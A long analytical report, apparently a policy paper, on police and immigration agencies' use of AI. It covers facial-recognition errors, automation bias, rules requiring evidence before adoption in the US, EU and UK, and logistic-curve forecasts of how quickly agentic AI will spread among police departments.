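DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so the extra safeguards apply. But in January 2026, eight months after officers began using the app, ICE had not finished assessing its effects or planning how to monitor harm. The app had no fail-safe and no process for appealing a wrong match. Federal rules gave agencies until April to meet the minimum standards or stop using high-impact systems. CBP released a facial recognition app for state and local police in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

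### Starting from the answer

The law professor Andrew Ferguson, who has also criticised AI-written police reports, expects police departments to put their camera footage, records and other data into one model and ask it for the most likely suspect. Police and prosecutors would then work backwards from the name the agent supplies to see whether it is right. Ferguson objects to working in this order. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he told Stateline.

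Ferguson exaggerates how new this is. Detectives have long started with a name from an anonymous caller or a DNA database and then looked for evidence. But a DNA laboratory can describe its method and error rates in court, and a detective can sometimes question an informant. An agent's answer may depend on many searches and inferences. If it takes five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

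0.95⁵ = 77 per cent.

To find a mistake, a detective has to check every step the agent took and the searches it did not run. A detective who starts with one plausible suspect may look mainly for evidence against that person and never learn who else could have committed the crime.

Vendors and some police agencies reply that the technology only assists officers, who must review and approve what it produces. Mark43 keeps logs of AI-assisted activity, and its product manager, Zach Barden, says that AI "should increase accountability, not reduce it". ICE's Elliston similarly says that Palantir's system gives officers leads and does not tell them whom to arrest. These accounts correctly describe who is formally responsible when systems operate at levels one and two, but how well review works as a safeguard depends on whether officers catch the errors.

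### Whether officers catch the errors

Facial recognition is the best test so far, because police have used it for years under rules that make an officer responsible for checking each match. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, partly because of a face match. She spent ten hours in jail before police admitted she was the wrong suspect. A person had reviewed the match and prepared the warrant without catching the error.

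Michigan Public reports that a federal judge found Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. An officer can therefore be formally responsible for a decision without being liable for it, if relying on the software's lead was legally reasonable. But Detroit changed its rules after this case and another one.

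Other departments have made similar mistakes. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation that EPIC's letter cites, found that police had ignored standards after facial recognition matches and had wrongly arrested at least eight people. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count because departments rarely publish how many matches they run or how many bad ones officers reject. Officers may catch most of the errors, and those cases would never make the news. But many wrong arrests also go unnoticed, especially if the person pleads guilty.

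People are poor at checking face matches even without pressure. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database and asked whether a given person was among them. Students were wrong more than half the time with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. The algorithm had already removed everyone who looked clearly different, which left only the hardest comparisons. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, which suggests that selection and training help more than practice.

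Psychologists call the wider problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to warn of problems, students using it missed more of them than students without one. Some also followed its advice when reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong. Detectives have more experience and more at stake than students in a simulator, but the officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise also missed planted errors in AI-written reports, and a participant at the San Francisco meeting described police tools whose outputs staff accepted without scrutiny.

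A more accurate system may weaken officers' review of its leads. An officer who sees one bad lead in three has reason to examine every one. If only one in 200 is bad, an officer could go months without finding an error and may stop looking. Wrong arrests could still fall, because there would be fewer bad leads to miss, so automation bias alone does not justify keeping a less accurate tool. But a department should not count on its officers to catch the errors that remain. It could measure how many they catch by planting false leads, much as TSA sends testers through checkpoints with mock weapons.

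Human review is most useful when the reviewer has other evidence to compare with the machine's result. In the Oregon case, Judge Kasubhai noted that nothing short of fingerprints would have made the woman's identity certain. Taking fingerprints gives an officer a second, largely independent test, while looking again at two similar photographs mostly repeats the first.

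## Rules that require evidence before or after purchase

Officers often miss a machine's mistakes, so it matters a lot whether anyone tests a tool before officers rely on it. Governments have begun to require some proof, but most of their rules are about whether a tool is lawful, accurate and fair. Few require an agency to show that the tool works better than the agency's existing methods, which is what the trials in Shreveport and Manchester measured.

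The table compares six approaches. The British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre, in June 2026. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a guide for agencies in March 2026.

| Approach | What someone must show | Who judges | When | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city ordinances | Likely impact, and a policy on use | City council | Usually before purchase | Council can refuse or restrict the tool |
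| US federal rules | Testing, impact assessment, safeguards | Mostly the agency itself | Before use | Agency must stop, unless it grants a waiver |
| EU rules on live facial recognition | Necessity for a listed purpose | Court or independent authority | Before each use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Police stop and delete the data |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Accuracy, records, human oversight | Usually the supplier | Before sale, from December 2027 | Regulators can order withdrawal |
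| PoliceAI | Accuracy, lack of bias, results in pilots | National centre and outside testers | Before national rollout | No announced stopping point |
| Council on Criminal Justice guide | Benefit over the alternatives | Head of the agency | Before purchase, after a pilot, then yearly | Advice to stop, with no penalty |

### Whether city councils ever refuse

In 2016 American campaigners began pressing cities to take control of police surveillance technology. The ACLU (2024) publishes a model ordinance that requires council approval. Where such laws exist, police must typically write an impact report and a policy for using the tool, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. In almost all of these places, elected officials then vote on the purchase.

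More than 20 places have passed such a law. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* examines those in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. Southerland supports abolishing police surveillance tools, so he had reason to look hard for refusals. By September 2021, four years after Seattle passed its ordinance, the city council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. Berkeley's review body had approved all four it considered.

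The evidence in these reviews could be thin. In Seattle's 353-page report on licence plate readers in patrol cars, the police offered six undated examples of arrests for serious crimes to show the readers' benefits. An advisory group wanted the police to delete the data after 45 days, but the council kept the limit at 90 days and approved the readers in early 2021.

Oakland's privacy commission examined the same technology more closely. It found only one case in which a reader had been instrumental in solving a crime, and that most searches took place within 48 hours of collection, though the police kept the data for two years. The commission had already recommended a two-year ban, largely because the police had not done the audits or filed the annual reports the law required. But the police could keep using the readers while a lawsuit over these failures went ahead, and an evidence rule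 achieves little if an agency can ignore it and keep the tool.

Refusals do happen, though not always through a vote against a purchase. Oakland's commission opposed a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. The backers withdrew the proposal, and the money went to street lighting. Southerland also reports that all four places banned particular technologies, mostly facial recognition. Oakland banned predictive policing after its commission found a forecasting feature in a crime analysis product it was reviewing. Worries about race and privacy seem to have driven these bans more than poor results did.

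The record may understate what the ordinances can do, because the councils were mostly reviewing tools the police already had, and those are harder to take away than a new product is to refuse. Boston's ordinance also requires approval when a department wants to use an existing tool in a new way, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Boston Passes Law Requiring Community Control*. This could matter a great deal for agentic AI, since a supplier can turn a search tool into an agent with a software update. But someone has to notice the update and report it. In Seattle, a detective acquired Clearview AI's facial recognition without going through the process. The city learned of it only through a resident's records request, and the detective received a reprimand.

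Ordinances also need political support to pass. Lawfare reports that the mayor of Northampton, Massachusetts, vetoed one in 2017 and that the mayor's office in St. Louis delayed another by at least six months. Stateside's *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance* notes that Austin's council has more recently considered such an ordinance.

### The federal deadline and its exits

City ordinances do not bind federal agencies such as ICE. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, sets the rules for those agencies. It has no general exemption for law enforcement, and it covers AI that an agency uses to carry out an enforcement action. It excludes AI in national security systems, which come under separate policies.

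Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put seven safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists them: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback. An agency could meet all seven requirements without running a controlled evaluation.

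The memo also applies only to the part of a system that uses AI. That helps explain how DHS could assess ELITE, ICE's map of possible deportation targets, as software for reading addresses. Because the memo creates no rights for the public, someone whom officers wrongly arrest cannot sue an agency for violating the memo.

The deadline had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. But DHS and the Department of Justice, which together run most federal law enforcement, published no update by the deadline.

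DHS posted its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. But ICE had moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its entries on safeguards. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum requirements. CBP lowered the risk category of a tool that checks travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed.

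Agencies can also grant themselves a waiver if a safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. They must publish their waivers, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. FedScoop found only one waiver in use in April, at the Department of Energy. Changing a tool's category is easier than publicly admitting that it doesn't meet the rules, so the number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance.

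ICE did retire one high-impact system, the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019. The score rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. ICE gave no public reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it retired the score because of the deadline, poor results or a replacement product.

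### The European Union's bans and postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some police uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. How far it covers lists of people depends heavily on the word "solely", since a police force can usually point to some other fact about a person on its list.

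The Act also restricts live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Police may use it in public places for only three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes

A member state must first pass its own law allowing such use. Police then need a court or an independent authority to approve each use. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused. This is the strictest check in the table, because someone outside the police decides and a refusal takes effect immediately. The police must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, but they don't have to show that facial recognition has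 worked in similar cases.

A third group of police tools is legal but "high-risk", including AI that assesses the reliability of evidence. Suppliers will have to document these systems, test their accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. In most cases the supplier checks its own compliance. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Police forces therefore have another 16 months to buy high-risk tools before the duties apply. The Act, like the American memo, does not cover national security.

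### PoliceAI and the 2027 rollout

Britain, which has left the EU, has chosen to promote and test police AI through the same body, a centre hosted by the College of Policing. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced £75 million for the centre over three years. In 2026–27, up to ten of the 43 forces in England and Wales will try tools that sort and summarise digital evidence and help prepare it for disclosure to the defence. Independent testers will check AI models for accuracy and bias.

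Central testing is an improvement on leaving each force to judge a sales pitch, as British councils had to with street cameras. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the minister, Jones, pointed out that most products rely on the same few underlying models, so having 43 forces check each one separately would be wasteful. But testing a model does not show how officers will use it. Jones recalled that an AI model had invented a football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, and that West Midlands Police had relied on the error in a decision.

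The timetable leaves little time to act on poor pilot results. The pilots run until the end of the financial year in March 2027, and the announcement says the tools will reach all forces that same year. Other official statements are less definite. Jones said the government would "look to scale" the tools over 2027, and the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes the pilots as "with a view to scaling". None of these statements specifies a pilot result that would stop the rollout.

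Ministers have also promised the benefits in advance. Jones said that AI would free at least 6 million hours of police time by the end of 2028, equal to 3,000 full-time officers. That works out at

6,000,000 ÷ 3,000 = 2,000 hours per officer,

or about a year's full-time work. The comparison is therefore right only if forces save 6 million hours every year. If that is the total for the whole period to 2028, the gain is much smaller. The early evidence consists mainly of striking cases, such as 800 hours of kidnapping footage that software reviewed in three hours. Hertfordshire's pilot of AI-drafted witness statements, which added time to the average incident, is a reason to wait for the averages.

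PoliceAI could still run a fair test with a rollout date set. It could randomise the order in which the remaining forces receive the tools, as researchers did with Washington's body cameras. It could also randomly choose which cases within a force are handled with the tools, and so learn within months whether the tools save time. It would take longer to find out whether a summary had left out a document that would have helped the defence, because someone would have to read the original files.

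The government has also promised a public register of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026. Jones said that every force would have to complete it, but Statewatch's *England and Wales* quotes a government factsheet in which ministers only "expect" chief constables to complete it, though they will act if some do not. Forces may also be able to leave out details for security or commercial confidentiality. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign page from the civil liberties group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing and an independent regulator that could enforce it.

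The government is paying for 40 more live facial recognition units, which will triple capacity, before Parliament has set limits on their use through the Police Reform Bill. An inquiry by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee (*New inquiry*, 2026) opened on 25 November and will examine whether police technologies are delivering their intended benefits. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027, so the committee could report before the national rollout is complete.

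### American guidance without enforcement

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets the most demanding test of usefulness, but no agency has to follow it. It covers five phases: defining the problem, classifying the risk, writing the contract, putting the tool into use and monitoring it. Under its guidance, an agency should compare the tool with the best other use of the same money, set criteria for success before a pilot begins, and then make a formal decision to go ahead or stop.

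Tools that could affect a stop, search or arrest also need validation by experts with no ties to the supplier or the agency. The guide would rule out any system that makes decisions about liberty that humans cannot substantially review, or that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless the agency can fix the problem. Mobile Fortify would probably fail that screening if ICE officers treat its matches as final.

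The task force behind the guide included police leaders, civil rights advocates and AI developers, and Microsoft was among its funders. The guide's main weakness is that a department with 20 officers is unlikely to have the lawyer, technical expert and community representatives it recommends for assessing a risky system. Even a larger agency needs someone who can check a supplier's figures. A participant at the National Policing Institute's San Francisco meeting described an agency that examined the data behind a supplier's success claims and found a fundamental flaw in the method. The task force suggests shared reviewers or lists of approved suppliers as possible solutions. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* explores how Congress and the states could turn the task force's advice into lasting rules.

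The FBI can set rules for nearly every American police agency, because agencies must follow its data security policy to use its criminal records systems. But the policy's June 2026 edition has no rule on generative AI. Handlogten found that California's justice department did not mention AI when it summarised the changes for the state's agencies in July. A security policy could easily include a rule on what officers may paste into a chatbot. Such a rule would protect confidential records, but it would not show whether the chatbot's answers were any good. State laws that require officers to disclose AI-written reports do not show this either.

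### The cost of waiting for proof

Many police leaders think demanding proof first would keep useful tools from officers and victims. The National Policing Institute's president told the San Francisco meeting that what policing lacked was a framework for preparing agencies, "not prohibition, not regulation". In Britain, Blair Gibbs, who directs the Police Foundation think tank, welcomed PoliceAI and urged it to "make fast decisions".

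Delay does have a cost. Suppose a tool would save a million hours a year across 43 forces of equal size, which is the total saving Jones expects from software that redacts documents and recordings. If ten forces try it while 33 wait six months for the results, and the tool works, the wait costs

1,000,000 × 33/43 × 0.5 = about 384,000 hours.

But suppose the tool instead wastes as much time as it was meant to save, and the 33 forces have signed three-year contracts. The loss from buying at once is then six times the loss from waiting for a tool that works. On these assumptions, waiting is the better choice if the chance of failure is above one in seven. The case for waiting is weaker if the tool neither saves nor wastes time, because forces then lose only its price and the cost of training. It is also weaker if forces can cancel early.

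A second objection is that products change faster than researchers can test them, as happened with the model behind Draft One. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that Northumbria University researchers mapping police AI in Britain also warn that it is moving faster than most people in the system appreciate. This is a good reason not to treat one trial as permanent approval or rejection, but it does little to justify buying on a supplier's word, because a testimonial about last year's version is as out of date as a trial of it.

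Tests can also be quicker than the objection implies, as the Manchester trial of Draft One was. An agency could keep a set of old cases with known answers and run each new version on them within days. This would catch a drop in accuracy, though not a change in how officers behave. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a new assessment after every major update for this reason.

How much proof an agency needs before adopting a tool should depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. A department can reasonably test a scheduling assistant while using it, with a short contract and a date for deciding whether to continue. If an app leads officers to detain people, the department should test it before use, because nobody can give a wrongly detained person the time back. That rule should have an emergency exception as narrow as the EU's 24-hour one.

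## Forecasting the adoption of agentic AI from the record

The faster agencies adopt agentic AI, the less time governments have to write such rules. A common way to forecast something new is to collect similar past cases, known as a reference class, and assume that the new case will fall within their range. This keeps a forecaster from relying on a supplier's enthusiasm or a critic's alarm, but the forecast depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks.

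### Seven earlier cases

| Case | Trigger | Main funder | Speed | First sound evaluation | Evidence lag | Measured effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompStat | New York's fall in crime | Police departments | 33% to 60% of large departments, 1999–2006 | 2005 or 2015 | +5 to +15 years | Perhaps 10% less crime | Mostly kept, often in weak form |
| British street cameras | Bulger murder | Councils and Home Office | 3 to over 500 systems, 1990–2003 | 1995 or 2005 | −2 to +7 years | 13% less crime, but no effect on violence | Kept |
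| Body cameras | Ferguson | Mostly local budgets | 24% to 80% of the largest departments, 2013–2016 | 2013 or 2017 | −2 to +2 years | Fewer complaints, no clear effect on force | Kept |
| Licence plate readers | No single event | Mostly local agencies | A third to 59% of large agencies, about 2010–2014 | 2010 | −4 to 0 years | More cars recovered, no fall in theft | Still widespread, with many exits in 2026 |
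| Predictive policing | Vendors' claims | Federal research grants, then local budgets | No reliable count | 2014 | +3 or more if crime maps count, otherwise about 0 or less | No clear fall in crime | Often dropped or absorbed into other products |
| TSA behaviour detection | Fear of terrorism after 2001 | Congress | 42 to 176 airports in about five years | None | At least +8 years | Unknown | Post abolished, method kept |
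| AI-written reports | Staff shortages | Local budgets | Hundreds of departments in two years | 2024 | Negative | No clear time saving | Still spreading |

The ranges in the lag column reflect disagreement over what counts as adoption or as a sound evaluation.

A shocking event or a single buyer drove the fastest adoptions. CompStat had neither and took far longer to spread. Evaluations have also tended to come sooner for newer technologies. Lum and colleagues found about 70 studies of body cameras by June 2018, compared with five evaluations in September 2013, and the trial of AI-written reports came out five months after the product's launch. Getting evidence sooner has not clearly made agencies more selective, since plate readers and AI-written reports both kept spreading after disappointing trials.

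In four of the seven cases, the first large or well-controlled trial found no clear effect on the main result that supporters had promised. They had said that body cameras would reduce the use of force, plate readers would reduce car theft, forecasting software would reduce crime, and AI-written reports would save time.

### Fitting the curve

The S-shaped adoption curve has a simple formula, the logistic:

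share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share of agencies that will eventually adopt. The midpoint m is the date when half of those agencies have done so, and k measures how steep the curve is. The share passes 10 per cent of the ceiling ln(9) ÷ k years before the midpoint, and 90 per cent the same time after it. The time between the two is therefore

2 × ln(9) ÷ k = ln(81) ÷ k = 4.39 ÷ k.

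From the 1999 survey, Weisburd and colleagues forecast that CompStat would take 10.2 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption, from 1996.4 to 2006.6. That gives k = 4.39 ÷ 10.2 = 0.43 and a midpoint of 2001.5. They used a bell curve to build their S-curve, but the logistic has almost the same shape. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the formula gives 32 per cent for late 1999, close to the 33 per cent they found.

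With the ceiling lowered to 75 per cent, the surveys of 1999, 2006 and 2013 give k = 0.24 and a midpoint in late 2000, which is almost unchanged, but the spread takes about 18 years, almost twice as long as before. A curve with three adjustable numbers will nearly always pass close to three surveys, so the good fit proves little. The curve also implies that 7.5 per cent of large departments were using CompStat in 1991, three years before New York introduced it. Actual adoption rose more steeply at first and then slowed.

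Large departments took up body cameras much faster. In 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 21 per cent of the 16 departments serving a million people or more used them, as did 30 per cent of the 36 in the next size class and 20 per cent of the 53 in the class below. Together, that is 24 per cent of the 105 departments serving at least 250,000 people. For 2016, Hyland grouped departments by number of officers instead of residents, and found that 80 per cent of the 98 with at least 500 officers had acquired cameras. The two groups are about the same size and probably overlap heavily, but they aren't identical.

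The formula becomes a straight line if we take the logarithm of share ÷ (K − share). With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the figures are

- 2013: ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) = −1.15
- 2016: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39
- k = (1.39 + 1.15) ÷ 3 = 0.85

Adoption then takes 5.2 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, with a midpoint in the spring of 2014. Counting only departments that had put cameras into service by 2016 (70 per cent) lengthens the rise to 6.6 years. Using 2020 as the second date, when roughly 92 per cent of the largest departments had cameras, lengthens it to 8.6 years. The midpoint falls a few months before the Ferguson shooting, and the formula does not account for the shooting or the protests that followed. A forecaster working in July 2014 would probably have expected a slower rise.

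The share of local police departments that let officers use stun guns, including Tasers, rose from 7 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent in 2007 and 81 per cent in 2013.

| Technology | Agencies | Ceiling | k | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Largest departments | 100% | 0.51–0.85 | 5–9 |
| Stun guns | All local departments | 83% | 0.47 | 9 |
| CompStat, 1999 forecast | Large departments | 100% | 0.43 | 10 |
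| CompStat, later surveys | Large departments | 75% | 0.24 | 18 |
| Body cameras, 2013–2016 | All agencies | 100% | 0.21 | 21 |

For large departments, the range is therefore about 5 to 18 years. Most technologies take longer. In Grübler's samples, 25 to 30 per cent took between 15 and 30 years, and roughly half took more than 30.

### The forecast

The ceilings, start dates and probabilities in the next table are this report's own estimates. They cover American local police departments with at least 100 officers, of which there were about 665 in 2016. They include only official, routine use, not trials or officers' unapproved use of chatbots. The start date is when a technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

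| Level of AI | Ceiling | Start date | Share at end of 2030, bought separately | Share at end of 2030, arriving as an update | Chance that over half use it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: drafts or summarises | 90% | Mid-2025 | 27–84% | 90% | 85% |
| Two: searches databases and proposes leads | 70% | Mid-2027 | 14–49% | 66% | 45% |
| Three: acts outwardly | 50% | Start of 2028 | 9–30% | 45% | 10% |
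| Four: leads to coercion without a person deciding | 10% | Start of 2032 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For purchases, the lower figure assumes CompStat's 18-year spread and the higher one assumes five years, as with body cameras. For example, if level two takes five years, its midpoint is 2.5 years after mid-2027, at the start of 2030. A year later the share is

70% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.88 × 1)) = 49%.

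Level one has a 90 per cent ceiling because drafting and summarising fit easily into existing work. Search agents have a ceiling close to CompStat's because they need connected records, and some cities will refuse to let an agent search them. Level three has a lower ceiling because mistakes reach the public directly. There is a 10 per cent chance that more than half of departments will use it, which would mean this ceiling is too low.

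Level three has attracted some early interest outside police departments. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42 per cent of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The 42 per cent includes centres only considering AI, and transcription and translation are at level one, so the figure is weak evidence of how many centres let software answer callers.

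An S-curve does not suit immigration enforcement, where one agency can adopt a product for the whole country. ICE already pays for one service that uses agents, despite its stated caution about them. The chance that ICE will routinely use agents to search databases by the end of 2028 is about 80 per cent. The chance of a clear case of level four at ICE or CBP by the end of 2030 is about 25 per cent. This second estimate is far higher than the one for any single police department, because ICE officials have already described a match in the agency's face recognition app as definitive.

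Researchers now test police technology much sooner than they used to, so there is about a 60 per cent chance that a sound controlled evaluation of a police search agent will appear before half of the eventual buyers commit. There is about a 40 per cent chance that the first such evaluation will find a clear improvement in the main promised result. The second estimate is higher than the earlier cases alone would justify, because AI models are improving so quickly.

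### When an agent arrives as an update

A department buying its first body cameras had to find money, choose a supplier and train its officers. If an agent is a new feature of software the department already has, much of that work is done. Henry and colleagues found in 2025 that 97 per cent of responding agencies with more than 100 officers had body cameras, and about 88 per cent of such agencies with cameras kept the video on an outside company's cloud service. Together that makes

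0.97 × 0.88 = 85 per cent

of large agencies that a supplier could reach with an update to its storage system. The true share is probably somewhat lower, given the survey's low response rate.

The update column in the forecast table assumes that the spread takes three years, which is faster than in any case in the record. For level two, the midpoint then comes a year earlier, at the start of 2029, and the share at the end of 2030 rises from 49 to 66 per cent.

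Software updates could also move equipment from one level to another. If an update lets a drone choose where to fly, a department that bought a human-piloted camera drone has a level-three system without a new purchase. In 2013 fewer than one in 200 local police departments used drones. By October 2025 nearly every major metropolitan area had a police agency with them, according to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025), although some of the largest cities did not. Seattle's police, for example, had no drone programme, but those in nearby Everett, Redmond and Renton did.

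However, departments may not use a feature just because they can switch it on. By 2025, for example, few agencies had adopted AI that reviews body-camera footage. Officers may welcome a search agent more, because it helps them rather than checking on them. But a supplier may charge extra for the agent, and a department still has to connect its records and decide who may search them. The chance that more than half of large departments use level two by the end of 2030 is therefore 45 per cent, even though the update calculation puts the share of departments using it at 66 per cent.

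Software updates also make adoption harder to count, because they can add an agent that the agency never decided to adopt. Purchasing records won't show what officers regularly use, so surveys will need to measure it.

### How the method would have done before

We can test the formula by fitting it to early figures for older technologies and comparing its forecasts with what happened. In each case below, the curve assumes that every agency will eventually adopt the technology.

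- **CompStat:** the 1999 forecast implied 90 per cent of large departments by mid-2006, and the survey found 60.
- **Stun guns:** the figures for 2000 and 2007 imply 95 per cent of local departments in 2013, and the survey found 81.
- **Body cameras:** the figures for all agencies in 2013 and 2016 imply 67 per cent in 2020, and the survey found 62.

All three forecasts were too high, by 30, 14 and 5 percentage points. These errors are why the ceilings for agentic AI are set below 100 per cent, but the ceilings are guesses. If the faster purchase estimate for level two is too high by as much as the CompStat forecast was, the actual figure would be 19 per cent rather than 49.

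No one could have worked out the right ceiling from early figures alone, because a curve heading for 50 per cent adoption looks almost the same as one heading for 100 while few agencies have adopted. CompStat's ceiling was easier to guess because many departments had told the researchers they had no plans to adopt it. Nobody has asked a representative sample of police departments about their plans for agentic AI.

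Seven cases also leave wide margins of error. For example, none of the seven technologies disappeared because of a controlled evaluation alone. If each had an independent chance p of ending that way, the probability that none would is (1 − p)^7, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 35 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with evaluations alone ending as many as one technology in three. In fact, the cases are not independent, because many of the same departments made the decisions and Axon sold several of the products.

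### Technologies missing from the list

The seven cases are prominent partly because they spread widely or caused controversy. A technology that a few departments tried and dropped would attract little research, so the list probably makes wide adoption look more common than it is. In 2013, only 6 per cent of local departments used cameras attached to weapons, and 4 per cent used gunshot detection. Gunshot detection had been on sale since the 1990s, yet half of the 16 departments serving a million people or more did not have it. Adding such products to the reference class would lower the adoption ceilings.

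The list may also exaggerate how often police act before there is evidence. Hot-spot policing, for example, had a strong trial early on. In 1988 and 1989 Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose 55 of 110 high-crime places in Minneapolis for extra patrols. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent relative to the other places. They published the results in 1995, and by 2006 most large departments had adopted hot-spot policing. Anthony Braga and colleagues later found that it reduced crime or disorder in 62 of 78 tests.

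The evidence lag for hot-spot policing is therefore probably negative, and this time the early evidence was good. But the trial may not have caused the spread. Crime-mapping software and CompStat meetings were spreading in the same years, and both drew commanders' attention to clusters of crime. Hot-spot policing was also easy to introduce, since a department could send its existing officers to different places.

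Problem-oriented policing shows that good evidence does not guarantee wide adoption. Herman Goldstein, a law professor at Wisconsin, proposed in 1979 that police should study a recurring problem, deal with its causes and check whether the response had worked. Researchers reported promising results from Newport News, Virginia, in 1987, and from a randomised trial in Jersey City in 1999. A later review of 34 studies found that the approach reduced crime and disorder by about a third on average. Yet many departments practise it only superficially. It requires weeks of analysis, which the commanders in Lowell and Newark had little time or training to do. An agent that answers a detective's question in seconds fits existing work much better, so it could spread faster than problem-oriented policing even with much weaker evidence.

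DNA testing is a more encouraging comparison. Alec Jeffreys developed DNA profiling in England in 1984, and in its first murder investigation it cleared a young man who had confessed. In a New York murder case in 1989, scientists for both sides agreed that the laboratory's results were unreliable, and the judge excluded its claim of a match. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in 1992 and 1996. Outsiders examined its accuracy while its use was still limited. Evidence about its effect on ordinary investigations took longer. In a randomised trial published by the Urban Institute in 2008, police identified suspects in burglaries and other property crimes more than twice as often when a laboratory tested the DNA.

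Courts could force laboratories to improve because prosecutors wanted to show the DNA match to a jury. A search agent's lead may never reach a courtroom, because a detective can use it to find a suspect, then collect other evidence and present only that at trial. Search agents are therefore much less likely than DNA testing to face an early challenge in court. AI-written reports are more likely to be challenged than search agents because the report itself is part of the case.

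### Trials of products that no longer exist

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach 27 hours for public models.

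Suppose a police trial takes 18 months from choosing a product to publishing the result. At that pace, the horizon would by then have grown by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 3.6) = 2^5 = 32.

Agentic AI changes quickly, so a trial may find no benefit because of a fault that the next version no longer has, such as often losing track halfway through a case file. Police in Atlanta and Shreveport had much weaker grounds for discounting disappointing results from forecasting software, because its methods changed slowly. Rapid change also makes favourable results a less reliable guide, because a new version may make different mistakes.

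Time horizons are an imperfect guide to police work, though. A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can run the code to see whether it works, but a detective often has no quick way to check a name it suggests. Some obstacles, such as the data entry that police reports require, also have little to do with the model. Faster progress makes agents more likely to be useful, but it does not speed up a council's budget cycle to the same degree.

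The figures make the slow end of the forecast less plausible. If level two took 18 years to spread, as CompStat did, it would not reach 90 per cent of its ceiling until about 2045. Departments that want a product improving this quickly are unlikely to take that long to adopt it.

### What could slow the spread

Public opposition currently slows adoption more than anything else, as the cancelled plate-reader contracts show. Search agents could face the same opposition because they become more useful as they reach more records, and residents who object to one shared database may object more to software that searches ten. A state ban would have the largest effect, since it could remove hundreds of departments from the market at once. Opposition should affect drafting tools less because they attract less attention.

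Courts affect particular uses of agentic AI more than they affect total adoption. A prosecutor who refuses AI-written reports can stop their use across a county, but a search agent's leads will seldom come up in court. Courts are likely to be a much stronger barrier at level four, where the government would have to defend a detention that no officer had decided on.

Liability seems to be a weaker deterrent to adopting agentic AI than many people expect. A wrongful arrest can cost a city money, but Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit failed. Unless judges begin to treat reliance on an agent as unreasonable, a police chief has limited financial reason to delay adoption.

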